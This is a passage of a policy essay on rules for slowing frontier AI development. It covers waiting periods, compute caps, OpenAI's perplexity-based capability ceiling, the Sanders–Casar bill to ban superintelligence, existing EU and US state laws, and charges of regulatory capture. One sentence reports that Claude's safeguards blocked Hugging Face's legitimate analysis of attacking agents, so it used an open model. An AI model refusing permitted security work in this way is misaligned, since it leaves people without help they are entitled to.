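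Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, whose worked example supplied several of Gan's figures. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait, which Anthropic has adopted voluntarily, would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Both estimates come from one model, so neither is independent evidence for the other.

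The total delay can be longer than a single wait because each new model brings another. If each new model would make researchers 20 percent faster, as in the earlier example, ten 60-day waits would lose 120 days of work. The loss is much smaller than the 600 days of waiting because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. This rule alone would gain a few months, whereas Amodei hoped in September that pacing would gain an extra year or two.

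Even that may be optimistic. Lifland assumed that the rule would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement, but Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". If "significantly" meant 10 percent better on some test, a company could make eight improvements of 9 percent each and nearly double its model's score without having to wait.

#### Thresholds or limits on computing

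The fifth rule could slow development much more, because a regulator could block training until safeguards caught up, however long that took. Lifland agrees that governments should have this power but doubts anyone can yet measure risk well enough to avoid disputed judgments. Amodei wants a defined administrative process so that decisions to block a model aren't arbitrary or secret.

The regulator would also need to be ready to enforce the rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes OpenAI's June blueprint for federal rules on this point. The blueprint would give the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation the job of measuring recursive self-improvement. It reads like a list of obligations, but some depend on others being met first. For example, a government can't enforce a limit on self-improvement until someone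 has worked out how to measure it.

Lifland would rather cap the computing power that each developer may use for AI research. This is the closest of these proposals to the common rule in Gan's model. An inspector would have to check how a company divides its chips between research and serving customers, but wouldn't have to judge how dangerous its models are. A company might still cheat by recording capability experiments as safety research or as work for customers.

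### OpenAI's ceiling on capability

On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI proposed two limits that address different parts of the gap between corporate incentives and humanity's interests. Requiring safeguards before each capability threshold is meant to stop careful companies from losing ground to careless ones. A ceiling on superintelligence would remove the reward for being first to build systems above it, because no company would be allowed to build them. The ceiling could rise as safety techniques improved and people became more capable.

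OpenAI would define the thresholds partly by *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 16 means the model is as unsure of the next word as someone guessing among 16 equally likely words, so a lower number is better. The number also depends on how the model divides the text. If a second model predicts whole words equally well but splits each word into two pieces, its perplexity per piece could be 4, because 4 × 4 = 16. A regulator would therefore have to require every company to use the same text and unit of measurement.

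OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that perplexity is also hard to compare between developers and doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. A company could stay below the threshold while making its model much more capable by giving it more time to think or better tools. OpenAI wants to use perplexity alongside other evaluations, which could catch some of these gains. But its published perplexity figures come from internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

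Diario TI also notes that OpenAI's statement doesn't specify who would verify compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI describes its limits as shared standards agreed between developers, whereas Amodei wants legislation. This exposes OpenAI's approach to more of the antitrust problem, because competitors that agreed to cap the quality of their products would have difficulty defending the agreement in court.

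### The bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want Congress to go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, pause advanced AI development until the department set safety rules, and permanently ban superintelligence. Several current employees of frontier developers endorsed the bill, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). One of them, OpenAI safety researcher Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

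The pause would directly slow development. In the House version, it would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, and the department would adjust the threshold every year. Companies could not train, modify or fine-tune these systems during the pause, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Read literally, this rule would also stop a company from retraining a model to fix a safety flaw.

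Computing power is easier to observe than capability. Ten thousand chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would take about 29 days to reach 10²⁵ operations, and a data centre of that size is hard to hide. But the threshold doesn't limit how well a company uses its operations. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability each year, then in three years a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁵ operations today using an eighth of the computing. The department would have to keep lowering the threshold to prevent this.

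Like OpenAI's ceiling, the ban would limit the prize, but this limit would never rise. Its effect depends heavily on the definition of superintelligence. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, sponsors Sanders and Casar include any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". A strict regulator could argue that some models already on sale in 2026 qualify, while a lenient one could let a company approach superintelligence by leaving a few human skills out of a model's training.

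The penalties are severe enough to change a company's decisions. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that companies could lose their authorisation to operate and forfeit intellectual property, and that some decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Prison partly solves the judgment-proof problem, because an executive can serve a sentence for taking a risk whose damages the company couldn't pay. Developers outside the United States would not have to obey the law, but the bill calls for international agreements to prevent other countries from building superintelligence.

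Both versions of the bill are still in committee and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January. Sanders plans to revive the bill in the next Congress, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Its prospects have improved since September because Democrats won both chambers in the November elections (Landes, *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*). But Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber. His Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of new models.

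### What the law already requires

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, the same threshold that would trigger the Casar-Sanders pause. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce systemic risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more. It can also restrict or recall a model in the European market.

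That power can slow sales in Europe, but a company could keep training in America. The EU's voluntary code of practice comes closer to limiting development itself. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. But each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so a company that wanted to race could make them lenient.

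California's SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and generally gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate.

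New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped this ban and replaced most of the text with language close to California's. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California.

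An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in force since January 2026, makes it illegal for employers to use AI in ways that discriminate against workers or applicants. A developer can comply without changing how fast it trains its models.

These provisions mainly give outsiders more information, and none limits how fast a company can develop AI. A company could find a danger, report it on time, carry on training and still comply with most of them. But they could slow a company down if an embarrassing report frightened its customers or strengthened a lawsuit.

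### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets rules that serve its own interests instead of the public's. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that pacing would lead to regulatory capture.

Its first argument is that writing risk reports and hosting evaluators takes lawyers and engineers whether a company is large or small. If compliance cost $50 million a year, that would be less than 0.1 percent of Anthropic's revenue but half the revenue of a start-up with $100 million. These costs might do the most harm to open models that anyone can download, which compete on price and may have no company behind them that could pay. After the July attack, Hugging Face used one of these models, GLM, to analyse what the agents had done, because Claude's safeguards blocked the work.

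The companies might also choose friendly evaluators. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but the magazine reports that it gets money from the charity Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Anthropic is paying another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years.

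Finally, the magazine describes an antitrust waiver as permission to form a cartel. Frontier developers spend enormous sums to keep up with each other, and if they all slowed down they could cut that spending without fear of falling behind. The magazine compares this to the Depression, when the head of General Electric proposed that government help companies form trade associations to keep prices up. In its railway example, the companies lobbied for published rates, which made it easier to catch a member that secretly undercut the others. Embedded evaluators could similarly make it easier to catch an AI developer that secretly broke a pact with the others.

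Others worry more about the regulator. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei has a plan for aligning AI but none for aligning the officials who could switch it off, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

#### Exemptions and independent evaluators

One way to address the concern about costs is to exempt small companies. California's extra duties start at $500 million in revenue, and Anthropic's June proposal for mandatory testing would cover only models above a computing threshold, according to *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026).

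An exemption for small developers helps only if its threshold is high enough. At $2 per chip-hour, the 29-day training run described earlier would cost about $14 million, so a fairly small company could cross the 10²⁵ threshold and then face compliance costs several times larger than its computing bill. A run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $140 million, and a company with that much to spend can more easily afford an evaluator. But a very high threshold might exempt a small developer with an unusually efficient and dangerous model.

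Anthropic's June framework would also bar evaluators from having financial ties to the companies they evaluate, and a system of ratings and assignments would prevent companies from shopping for a lenient evaluator, The Decoder reports. That would be stricter than Anthropic's present arrangements, in which it picks its own evaluators. An evaluator paid directly by the company would still have a reason to please it. Governments could avoid this by collecting a levy from all developers and paying the evaluators themselves.

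The cartel charge is harder to dismiss. Gan's common rule by definition maximises the developers' joint payoff, so critics are right that the companies could gain from slowing down together. But the public could gain too, if the race was exposing everyone to too much danger. A price war between the petrol stations in the first section, by contrast, doesn't endanger drivers. Congress could also make a waiver narrow enough that companies could agree to limit capability research but could still be prosecuted for fixing the price of a chatbot.

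These replies work better for some proposals than for others. A rule that preserved the current ranking of companies, or banned open models without evidence that they were dangerous, would benefit the leading companies whatever its effect on safety. But self-interest would be an unlikely reason for the leading company to lobby for a rule that slowed it more than its competitors.

### The charge that the rules are too weak

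Other critics think the proposals would hardly slow the leading companies. thezvi points out that the major developers already test their models before release, so a law requiring testing would change little unless a bad result had consequences. He says the same of risk reports and asks how Amodei would attach consequences to them.

Lifland disagrees on a more basic point. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, not one or two, because researchers are nowhere near knowing how to align superintelligence with high confidence. The American lead over China is much shorter. So he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume research, but only as fast as it needed to stay ahead.

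Amodei believes AI companies can make the risks very small if they make the right choices. If he is right about how quickly safety research can progress, a delay of a few months from each rule could be worthwhile, and several rules together might come close to the year or two he wanted. But even all five rules might only postpone the danger if Lifland is right.

The two charges against Amodei's proposals can both be true. A report that takes ten lawyers to write is a serious burden for a start-up but barely slows a company with thousands of employees. A waiting period has roughly the opposite effect, because a company needs few lawyers to leave a new model unused for 60 days, and the delay hurts most when the model is far better than its predecessor. People who fear a cartel and people who fear a catastrophe therefore both have reason to prefer waiting periods and computing caps to more paperwork,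 if someone independent checks the logs.
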